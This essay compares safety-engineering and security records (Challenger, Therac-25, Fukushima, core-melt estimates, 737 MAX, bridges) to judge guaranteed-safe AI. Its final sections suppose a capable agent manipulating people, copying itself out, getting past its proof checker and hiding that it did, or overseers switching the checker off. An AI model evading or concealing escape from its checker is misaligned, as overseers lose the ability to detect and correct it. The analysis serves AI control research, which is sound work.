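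*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that no statistical method can feasibly measure how reliable such software is. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because they may not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

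Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993. Under one standard way of representing ignorance, an observer who has watched a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, that is only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability, and Ladkin (2005) advises them to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. These positions are compatible because the difficulty depends on the failure rate claimed. Demonstrating a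 rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, which 30 machines could finish in six weeks.

### The Space Shuttle and the Therac-25

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman looked into how likely people at NASA considered such a loss. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported estimates from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher ones coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He noted that at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle daily for 300 years and expected to lose one.

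NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

The managers' figure had not looked absurd beforehand, since the first 24 flights had all returned safely. But by the 3/*t* rule, 24 safe flights show only that the loss rate is probably below 1 in 8. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA's analysts estimated the risk at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, there was an 8 per cent chance that 24 flights in a row would be safe.

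The managers had also treated a warning sign as a safety margin. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one a third of the way through. NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designer did not intend the beam to crack at all. Challenger then launched in colder weather than any earlier Shuttle, and the cold stiffened the rings. An assumption therefore failed as well, but the managers' figure had never had an adequate calculation behind it.

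In 1983 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, drew fault trees that gave a probability of four in a billion to the event "computer selects wrong mode". *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) found no justification for the number. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six people massive radiation overdoses.

In one of the faults, an operator who corrected a typing mistake within eight seconds could leave the beam set for X-rays while other parts of the machine were in position for electrons. In another, a counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program treated zero as meaning that no check was needed. An operator who pressed a key at that moment could fire the beam with the equipment out of place. In their calculation, AECL's analysts had allowed for worn hardware and random electrical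 disturbances but not for the programming mistakes that were the actual cause.

AECL trusted the Therac-25's software partly because much of it came from older machines with good safety records. The Therac-20, one of these machines, had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but its hardware interlocks stopped the beam and the worst result was a blown fuse. The older machines' records were accurate, but they were for software running with interlocks, which AECL removed from the Therac-25.

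After the second overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch, redesigned it and claimed that the Therac-25 was at least 100,000 times safer. Its engineers had failed to reproduce the fault, and four more overdoses followed. A later analysis assumed that software failed once in 10,000 hours, a rate AECL justified by past performance. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL acknowledged in its final report that the results depended on which rate the analysts chose.

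Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors contributed to the accidents, so in this case a proof that the code matched a sensible specification could have exposed both faults. The lesson about interlocks may not have lasted. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson reports that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use.

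### Core melts, predicted and counted

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, analysed two American plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its margin of error, and said it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

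Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared such estimates with the worldwide record in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* They counted ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years, treating the three reactors at Fukushima as one event. That is one melt per 1,450 reactor-years, or 14 times the 1975 estimate of one per 20,000. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If the 1975 estimate had been the true rate for all these reactors, the probability of ten or more melts would have been about six in a billion. Even at the 1975 study's upper bound, it would have been only 1.4 per cent.

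The phrase "all these reactors" is the weak point. The ten melts include those at a sodium-cooled experiment in California, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, three gas-cooled reactors and Chernobyl. Only three, at Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima, happened in commercial reactors of the two general types the 1975 study analysed. Half of the ten melts happened before 1970, when the industry was new.

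The American record alone can't show that the study's estimate was wrong. By the end of 2010, American reactors had run for a combined total of about 3,600 years, with one core melt among the commercial water-cooled plants. If the yearly chance of a melt was one in 20,000 per reactor, as the study estimated, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 16 per cent.

But narrowing can go too far. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, observed that after Fukushima many experts protected the credibility of risk assessment by explaining why the accident did not count against other plants. They said the reactors were old, the regulator was lax, or the operator had ignored advice. Each explanation may be true, but if analysts exclude every reactor that melts down, the remaining reactors will always have a perfect record.

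Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried four statistical models, which disagree by a wide margin about the chance of a core melt per reactor-year:

| Assumption of the model | Estimate before Fukushima | Estimate after Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every reactor and year has the same risk | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same, but starting from a 1990 risk assessment | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 |
| The risk falls steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
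| Recent years count for more than distant ones | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 |

In the third model, the risk falls by about 11 per cent a year, and the estimates are close to those of modern risk assessments. The two economists prefer the fourth model because a test showed that accidents in different years were not independent. In that model, a single accident cancels about 30 years of progress and multiplies the estimated risk by 44, although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten. A guarantee that one event can change this much is based on very little data.

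Other statisticians are more critical of the industry. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette wrote that empirical analyses "almost universally" found that these assessments dramatically underestimate the risk, according to *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the campaign group WISE International. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) puts the expected cost of Fukushima at $170 billion and finds that the largest accidents are outliers even under a distribution that already allows for extreme losses. With losses this uneven, the average loss from past accidents is a poor predictor of the next one.

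Critics also make mistakes. Shortly after Fukushima, two French authors divided four destroyed reactors by 14,000 reactor-years to get an accident rate, then multiplied it by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years. The result was 1.22, and they called an accident a statistical certainty. But 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, and on their assumptions the probability of at least one is about 70 per cent.

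Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, use a fleet of 400 reactors to show that the dispute matters in practice. Past events suggest a rate of one major accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which would mean one every 25 years across the fleet. Some assessments give a rate of one per million reactor-years, which would lengthen the interval to 2,500 years.

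### The wave at Fukushima

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 the operator, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 the water reached about 14 to 15 metres. The four worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, with most of their backup generators in basements. The water flooded the generators and switchgear, the cooling failed, and three cores melted.

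The tsunami plainly exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand, but this was foreseeable. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that evidence of earlier waves above 10 metres in the area appeared in the 1980s, and that the operator and regulator ignored it. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send 15.7 metres of water onto the site. Managers asked for more study and left the defences as they were.

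The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had used a more cautious design basis and put it nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

Fukushima also shows how a specification can miss the harm an accident causes. Nuclear safety analysts mostly count core melts, releases of radioactive material and deaths from radiation. Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation from the accident but have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and the years of displacement that followed. Reactor designers could have met every limit on radiation deaths without limiting the deaths from evacuation and displacement.

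### Different teams, same plant

Risk assessments can be tested without a long wait for accidents by having several competent teams analyse the same plant and comparing their answers. If the answers differ by a factor of 1,000, most of them must be badly wrong.

European researchers have run this test on ammonia storage facilities. In the late 1980s, 11 teams analysed one such facility, and about ten years later seven teams analysed another. The spread of three to four orders of magnitude that Leveson cites against risk assessment comes from these exercises. In each exercise, the teams had the same documents and site, but they made different, defensible choices about which leaks to consider, which failure data applied and how the gas would disperse, and the differences multiplied.

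In a more demanding exercise, at a reactor-control simulator in Halden, Norway, teams of analysts predicted how often operators would fail at particular tasks in an emergency. Real crews then attempted those tasks, so the predictions could be checked against the results. Predictions for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. The analysts were better at ranking the tasks by difficulty than at estimating the probability of failure for each one, so the analyses may be useful even where the final figure is not.

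The spread doesn't mean that every published figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Teams that work for a regulator get more similar answers because they follow the same rules and use the same data. But their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since a shared assumption can make all of them wrong in the same way.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators derived their target from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this allowance equally among them, so each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

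Certified flight software has a very good record. Before 2018, no published investigation had blamed a fatal airliner crash on flight software that failed to meet its specification. In accidents such as the Warsaw overrun, the software worked as designed.

In one close call, in October 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false spikes of data, and a gap in the flight-control software's filtering turned them into a command to dive. The plane pitched down hard enough to injure more than 100 people. Australian investigators found no other such event in about 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. One event in 28 million hours is 36 times the limit for a catastrophic failure, but within the limit of one in ten million hours for the less severe class of failures that seriously injure a few people. The guarantee therefore arguably held, despite the mistake in the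 design.

The safety guarantee did not hold for the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. This assumption let Boeing rate a false activation in ordinary flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic", which raised the permitted rate from one in a billion hours to one in 100,000. It also let MCAS rely on a single sensor, because the rules forbid designs in which one failure alone can have a catastrophic effect, but allow them when the effect is only major.

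In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while other alarms sounded. The crew never worked out the cause. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew who had been told about MCAS lost control after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. American investigators found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A congressional inquiry found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic.

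MCAS met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing had made a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, and had made it before calculating any failure rates.

Downer doubts that calculation produced aviation's good safety record. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that no test or analysis could have established a failure rate of one in a billion, for reasons like those of Butler and Finelli. He credits stable designs and long service instead. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, airlines fly them for enormous numbers of hours, and investigators study each failure so that engineers can correct it. Manufacturers then apply most of what they learned to the next model.

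This explains why reactors have not done as well. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 127 million hours, spread across many designs. The world's airliners fly that many hours in a year or two. It also fits the 737 MAX, whose trouble came from a new function added to a 1960s design. But even if an aircraft type has flown 100 million hours without a particular kind of failure, the 3/*t* rule implies only that the failure happens less than about once in 33 million hours, which is still 30 times short of the target.

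People who work on certification can fairly reply that Downer and the statisticians attack a claim the rules do not make. American guidance presents the calculations as support for engineering judgement and says that analysts cannot feasibly estimate how many errors remain in software. Developers of the most critical programs therefore publish no failure rate for their code. They trace each requirement to the code, test every decision in it and have independent people check the work.

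John Rushby, a computer scientist who studies aircraft certification, has explained how this effort could support a very low rate. Let *p* be the probability that a program contains no dangerous fault, and *q* the chance of failure per flight if it does contain one. Then

*P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ*

If careful development makes assessors 99 per cent sure that the program is free of dangerous faults, the fleet has at least a 99 per cent chance of never suffering such a failure, however many flights it makes. Early service then gives evidence that *q* is small. This argument avoids billions of hours of testing, but assessors still have to justify the 99 per cent, and their best evidence is the record of earlier programs developed by the same process. Downer's explanation therefore still applies, in a weaker form.

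New airliner designs partly test whether safety comes only from long service, because if it did, radically new designs would crash often while their makers learned. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with new digital controls and had its first fatal crash in 2013. The Airbus A320, which brought such controls to ordinary airliners in 1988, had four fatal crashes in its first six years, and several of them involved confusion between the pilots and the automation. Good development seems to have made the software in both aircraft reliable from the start, while their makers learned how crews would use it partly from accidents.

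### Whether theory made bridges safe

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what guarantees based on theory can achieve. They write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent a decade. If this account were right, it would be a striking precedent for AI.

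The first figure comes from a footnote in David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, quoted in the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870's* (2020). McCullough wrote that some forty American bridges a year fell in that decade, "or about one out of every four built". This compares the number of bridges that fell with the number built, and those that fell were not necessarily new. His example, the railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, was 11 years old when it collapsed in 1876.

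The arithmetic is also implausible. Forty collapses a year makes 400 in the decade. If those were a quarter of the bridges built, Americans built only 1,600. But *Engineering Success and Disaster* (Aldrich 1999) reproduces an 1889 estimate of 39,700 railway bridges at least 20 feet long. There were road bridges too. If half of those railway bridges existed in the 1870s, 400 collapses would be about 2 per cent of them.

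Aldrich also calculates failure rates for 1888 and 1889, which can stand beside the modern estimate behind the 0.4 per cent:

| Bridges | Failures per year | Failures per decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American wooden railway bridges, 1888–89 | 1 in 726 | 1.4% |
| American iron railway bridges, 1888–89 | 1 in 4,445 | 0.22% |
| Modern bridges, from one American state agency's records | 1 in 4,700 | 0.21% |

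The "under 0.4 per cent" comes from the upper end of the modern estimate's margin of error, one in 2,700 a year. The comparison is rough because the old count omits trestles and many bridges that floods or fires destroyed when no train was involved, while floods cause many modern failures. The true improvement must therefore be larger than these rows suggest, but nothing here supports a fall from 25 per cent. The modern records also show no construction period clearly more prone to failure and no clear benefit from later changes in design rules.

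The theory needed to design most of the failed bridges safely already existed. Competent engineers had been able to calculate the load on each part of a bridge since the 1840s. The top of the Ashtabula bridge could bear only 1.6 times its expected load, when good practice required at least five times. The engineer Theodore Cooper said the collapse taught the profession nothing new. Investigators blamed the railway president's design, but McCullough attributes the collapse to derailed wheels that tore up the floor. The accident could therefore count as either a calculation error or a case where conditions exceeded the design's assumptions.

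Bridges failed most often when a derailed train knocked them down, and few simply gave way under a train. American builders often joined the main parts with single pins, which was quick and cheap, but the loss of one part could bring down the whole bridge. Leading engineers did not consider these collapses design failures, and Cooper asked whether anyone seriously proposed bridges that could survive the impact of a train. Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge engineer, answered that as long as trains ran into bridges, a safe bridge had to withstand the impact. He could point to riveted bridges that had stayed up after losing several parts.

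Loads also increased. The Baltimore & Ohio's locomotives weighed about 10 tons in 1835, 53 in 1873 and 80 by the 1890s, so a bridge whose safety had been calculated correctly could become unsafe without anyone altering it.

One precedent from the bridge record supports the case for guaranteed safe AI. From 1884 New York required railways to submit drawings and load calculations for every bridge, and Stowell checked them. Many companies strengthened their bridges before sending in the plans, but he still found surprisingly many that were unsafe. The mathematics was already 40 years old, but bridges improved when owners had to write down their calculations and show them to an independent expert.

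### What people already knew

Flaws in the security cases were usually unknown until a researcher found them, but in several of the safety cases someone responsible for the system already had information that contradicted the guarantee. TEPCO had calculated a 15.7-metre flood, a Boeing pilot had responded too slowly in the simulator, and NASA had seen burnt O-rings. A better proof would not have helped in any of these three cases. The table can't show how common this is, because investigators write far more about disasters than about systems that ran without incident.

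| Guarantee | Outcome | What happened | Time until it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashtabula bridge, 1865 | Calculation wrong; possibly assumption exceeded | The top was too weak, and a derailment may have started the collapse | 11 years |
| Pin-connected iron bridges | Assumption exceeded | Derailed trains knocked them down | Repeatedly in the 1870s and 1880s |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Margin of error too narrow; core-melt rate unsettled | One melt in comparable American reactors, more in other designs | 4 years |
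| Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 | Calculation wrong | NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights | 25th flight |
| Shuttle engineers' 1 in 100 | Roughly held | The same two losses | None by 2011 |
| Therac-25 fault trees, 1983 | Calculation wrong | The analysts left out programming mistakes | 2 years |
| Therac-25 repair, 1985 | Calculation wrong | AECL had repaired the wrong thing | Months |
| Fukushima tsunami height, revised in 2002 | Assumption exceeded; specification missed the harm | The wave was more than twice as high; evacuation and displacement cost many lives | 9 years |
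| Onagawa site height | Held | The wave stayed below the plant | None in 2011 |
| Airbus A330 flight controls | Arguably held | One violent dive in 28 million hours, with no deaths | 14 years |
| Other certified flight software, before 2018 | Held | No known fatal crash from code that broke its specification | None by 2018 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, certified in 2017 | Assumption exceeded | Pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed | 19 months |

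## Which record fits which AI guarantee

In the two tables of outcomes, two of the 16 security guarantees held outright. Four of the 12 safety guarantees held, counting the Shuttle engineers' rough estimate and the Airbus controls that arguably passed. The safety rate is almost three times the security rate, but the difference is not a sound basis for predicting whether an AI guarantee will hold. The entries are not a fair sample of either field, and nobody has shown that an AI guarantee belongs with either group.

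### Choosing a class of past cases

Philosophers call the question of where a case belongs the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), explains that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. For example, by Bernstein's count, SIKE, the encryption scheme that fell to a ten-minute attack, had a 48 per cent chance of failure if classed with all the submissions, 25 per cent if classed with those that survived the first round, and 36 per cent if classed with NIST's selections.

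The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here gives 36 per cent. Submissions that relied on maps between elliptic curves form a narrower class, arguably the most relevant one, but SIKE was its only member.

Hájek argues that the problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, including those that define it as a frequency and those that treat it as a degree of belief. The grid operator therefore can't avoid the problem by asking an expert how confident she feels, because the expert also has to decide which past cases the controller resembles.

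*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem of choosing a reference class, though the tools can't solve it for a single case. A regulator with 5,000 AI guarantees on file could try several ways of grouping them and keep the one that predicted failures best, but no regulator has such a file yet.

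Forecasters meet the same problem when they take the outside view, which means predicting a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar projects. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes how he came upon the idea in the 1970s while leading a team writing a school textbook in Israel. After a year's work, the members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, and the book took another eight years.

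Fox had known about the other teams, yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes this as a general tendency. Decision makers treat their problem as unique and base their forecasts on plans and scenarios instead of past statistics, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. Engineers who issue an AI guarantee are in a similar position, because they can see the proof, the monitor and the backup, and have little reason to think about past cases such as a Wi-Fi handshake or an airliner.

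The outside view works well when the past cases are alike. *The outside view*, a textbook chapter, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 per cent, and that the planners of London's Crossrail adjusted their estimates using a database of earlier major projects. Kahneman adds that the method requires a properly chosen reference class, and calls the accuracy of his own forecast a fluke.

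Yudkowsky would set a stricter condition. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he says that people take an outside view when they can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried "pretty much the same thing", and that picking analogies to support an argument is a different activity. In *The Outside View's Domain*, he says textbooks make a good reference class because the same sorts of unforeseen delay affect all of them. He doubts that a record carries over between processes with very different internal causes.

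This objection also applies to Yudkowsky's own comparison between AI and computer security. He answers that his argument rests on selection for rare failures, which can occur without hackers. This is the right kind of answer because it names a cause of failure that AI and computer security share. The operator should likewise ask what could make the guarantee fail and where that cause has operated before.

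### Why a tally misleads

Cryptographers count a scheme as broken once somebody shows how to break it, and even an estimate can be enough. If Bernstein had counted only demonstrated attacks, the share of submissions he counted as broken would have fallen from 48 to 29 per cent.

Safety engineers mostly count a failure when it causes harm, while cryptographers count one when someone shows that a guarantee can be broken. By the cryptographers' standard, Fukushima's tsunami defences failed in 2008, when TEPCO's engineers calculated that flooding could reach 15.7 metres. The 737 MAX failed in 2012, when a test pilot reacted too slowly, before regulators had certified the plane. The Airbus that dived over the Indian Ocean would also count as a failure, so the safety record would look much worse.

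Reporting bias further distorts the comparison. A researcher who breaks a famous cipher can publish the attack, but one who tries for a year and fails usually has nothing to publish. Warnings have a similar bias, since a consultant who lists a threat that never materialises is rarely penalised. If 20 of 200 security proofs fail, and researchers write about 18 of the failures but only nine of the successes, two thirds of the proofs in the literature will be failures, although the true share is 10 per cent. Bernstein avoided this bias by counting every submission to one competition.

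Safety engineering's record has its own reporting bias. Disasters lead to public inquiries, but a company can keep a near miss or an unfavorable calculation private for years, so the published record leaves out many weaknesses that haven't yet hurt anyone.

Safety engineers can also divide failures by operating time to get a rate, such as ten core melts in 14,500 reactor-years. Security researchers would need to divide flaws by the effort spent looking for them, which is usually unrecorded. One serious flaw was found in OCB2 in 14 years, but nobody knows how long experts spent looking for it. If they spent ten hours, the flaw was easy to find and the method lasted that long by luck, but if they spent 10,000 hours, the method was fairly strong. The random tests of CompCert and lean-zip are exceptions because they did record the effort involved.

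Even a perfect count of attack hours would not work like a failure rate. A valve sticking in one reactor barely changes the chance that valves in other reactors will stick, but publishing a way to forge OCB2 messages makes forgery easy against every user at once, until they replace OCB2.

### Features that should decide the comparison

Five features of a guarantee matter more than the tally. The most important is what causes the guarantee's assumption to be exceeded. If publishing the assumption would make this more likely, that is a reason to look at the security record. An intruder who reads a grid model's assumptions learns where to attack, but the sea did not become more dangerous when TEPCO wrote down a design height of 5.7 metres. For an optimiser, the equivalent reason is that considering more plans would make the assumption more likely to be exceeded.

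How much anyone gains by searching for flaws also matters. A thief won't spend £50,000 to find a flaw that lets him take £10,000 from one site. If 100 sites run the same software, the flaw is worth £1 million, and if AI tools cut the cost of finding it to £5,000, even a single site is worth attacking. Widely copied software therefore attracts much more searching than a system built for one customer. Even a flaw that saves an optimiser only a few pounds can be worth finding, because its search costs almost nothing.

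Service experience counts only while the design stays the same. If developers replace a controller every three months, each version runs for at most 2,190 hours on one grid. By the 3/*t* rule, a failure-free record over that time shows only that failures happen less than once in 730 hours. With 500 identical sites, the same three months would give 1.1 million hours and a limit of one failure in 365,000 hours, provided the sites fail independently. That is doubtful when they share software. A national grid is also a single site, so it can't accumulate hours this way.

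Finally, people must be able to survive a failure and learn from it. Aviation improved because the industry can lose one aircraft, read its flight recorder and fix the others. Cryptographers learn with less harm, because they break many schemes on paper before anyone depends on them. Neither field could learn this way if people could not recover from the first failure or did not notice it.

The source of the exceedance and the gain from searching indicate which field has already met the same cause of failure. Service experience, design changes and the chance to learn indicate how far that field's rates, and its improvement over time, will carry over. For three AI guarantees, the features look roughly like this:

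| Feature | Grid controller | Verified software on the internet | Checker for a highly capable agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of exceedance | Mostly weather, equipment and outdated data; also the controller's own search and intruders | Outsiders | The agent itself; also outsiders |
| Gain from searching | Small savings for the controller, more for a saboteur | High, since one flaw works on every copy | Possibly very high |
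| Service experience | Decades for grids, little under AI control | Years of use, but few records of attack effort | None with agents this capable |
| Design changes | Slow for equipment, fast for software | Frequent updates | A new agent every few months |
| After a failure | Operators restore power and investigate | Developers issue a fix | People may not notice or recover |

### The grid controller

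*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists electrical grids among the problems that suit the approach. For Ammann, a suitable domain is one that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems whose outcome depends on what individual people do, unless there are enough people for their behaviour to average out.

A grid meets this condition only in part. Suppose a million households use one kilowatt each on average, with a standard deviation of one kilowatt. If they act independently, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only one megawatt. They are not fully independent, since many people put the kettle on at half-time in a football match, but engineers can plan for the match. The control room, however, may have only one engineer on duty, so her behavior isn't averaged with anyone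 else's. With the 737 MAX, Boeing made an assumption of this sort about how quickly a pilot would respond, and it was wrong.

Going by the safety record, the operator should expect the proof to be right about the generators and trouble to come from something the modellers left out or did not know about, such as a worn battery, a voltage limit or a slow response. Someone in the company may already know the missing fact. Reliability should improve with service if the company changes the design slowly. The operator should not expect tests to confirm a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours before launch, since that would take 34 years.

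Overall, the safety record fits this guarantee better, provided that the plans the AI selects fail no more often than approved plans picked at random. If they fail more often, weather and equipment statistics no longer describe the main risk. The security record is a better guide to the parts that an intruder can reach, where a decade without incidents is weak evidence of safety. It also helps with the controller's search for savings, which can find errors in the world model even when nobody is attacking.

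The company should therefore publish two statements instead of one number. One would give a rate for weather and equipment, which the company can estimate from operating records. The other would list what it assumes intruders cannot do, such as change a meter reading without a secret key. If the company invented a probability of attack and added it to the rate, readers couldn't tell which part came from data.

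### Verified software exposed to the internet

In November 2025 Dalrymple told ARIA that his leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands over dedicated wires. Many of those connections now use the internet, and the firewall would secure them.

The security record fits this case well because outsiders search for flaws, and one flaw can expose every site that runs the same version. Going by that record, a buyer should expect the theorem to hold and the attack to come through the runtime, the connecting code or some action that the specification does not forbid. A published list of assumptions is therefore especially valuable, as it was for seL4's users after Meltdown.

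The buyer should also expect flaws to take time to surface. ARIA now has its funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a red team attacks each verified system. Most of the flawed protocols and ciphers lasted five to 14 years, or 32 to 91 such cycles. Surviving one cycle is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure, unless the red team concentrates on the boundaries between verified and unverified code, where earlier searches found bugs quickly.

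A failure rate per hour would not mean much for such software, but safety engineering still helps. Someone has to install each fix, and someone needs the authority to cut a connection during an attack. If nobody has told the site's operator that the runtime needs an update, the firewall can fail for the same reason as the grid with the worn battery. Even a perfect firewall delivers a mistaken command from the control room unaltered, so a water company that buys one still needs a hazard analysis of its pumps.

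### A checker between a capable agent and the world

The third guarantee concerns AI systems that people can't safely deal with directly. Ammann has in mind agents that might manipulate the people they talk to, copy themselves out of the developer's computers or carry out AI research on their own. The agent would propose an action, and a checker would allow it only with a proof that the action meets the safety specification.

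Some security specialists already treat agents as possible attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Formal verification of security properties, which could be used to block unauthorised exfiltration, ranked ninth for importance. Threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. The rankings show what experts would like people to work on, but they aren't evidence that the work will succeed. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell red-teaming or agent monitoring.

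The security record is the more useful warning for this guarantee, and it supports a prediction of trouble more strongly than a prediction of safety. People have got around proofs by timing replies, splitting packets and reading a processor's cache, and a more capable agent could presumably do the same. But the professional hackers who failed against DARPA's vehicles had human skills and limited time, so their failure is weak evidence about an agent that is better at hacking.

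In his interview with ARIA, Dalrymple gave a reason for optimism: feedback from a proof checker's trusted kernel is much harder for an AI system to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover every case. He may still be right, but people have since used AI tools to find bugs in Lean's kernel, which shows that such a kernel is not immune to exploitation.

An analyst starting from safety engineering's record would look at the people around the checker, who might loosen its rules under pressure. Their loosening the rules may well be the first thing to go wrong, since an agent doesn't need to defeat a proof if someone will switch off the checker for it.

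Neither record fits beyond that point, because both consist of failures that somebody noticed. The researchers who broke WPA2 published their attack, and people around the world saw the flood at Fukushima. An AI agent that got past its checker might have a reason to hide it, and people would then keep counting the guarantee as one that held. The agent would also produce everything the checker sees, which few human attackers have been able to do.

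Time would not help as it has in aviation. A clean record would be evidence only about the agent that produced it, and only if people would have noticed a failure. The developer would soon replace that agent with a more capable one. If a failure were catastrophic, there might be no second case to learn from.

Designers can bring such a checker closer to a case that people understand by restricting what the agent may do. An agent that may only hand over software with machine-checked proofs raises most of the same problems as other verified software, although the software's author is unusually clever. An agent that may only choose among eight grid plans drawn up by engineers is much closer to the grid controller. Both records become less informative as the agent is given more freedom.

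### ARIA's promise and its change of direction

The people who make these guarantees have compared them with both fields. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), Dalrymple said that world models and proofs could give AI "the same kind of safety assurances" expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA committed £59 million over four years and gave balancing Britain's grid, which had cost £7 billion over 2022/3, as an example of where the work could bring benefits. On its programme page from the same year, ARIA promised "quantitative safety guarantees" and cited the same two industries.

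Nuclear power and aviation are an awkward pair of precedents. Estimates of core-melt risk still differ by orders of magnitude, while airliners owe much of their good record to a huge number of flying hours, which no new AI system has. The promise is reasonable if it means guarantees of the same form, each giving a number backed by a stated model. A four-year programme could not show that AI systems had matched aviation's results.

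The programme then changed direction in several steps. In November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have found no team worth funding. He gave two reasons for turning to software and security. First, AI might change society sooner than he had assumed, so the programme needed faster results, and feedback comes faster in information technology. Second, people would need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

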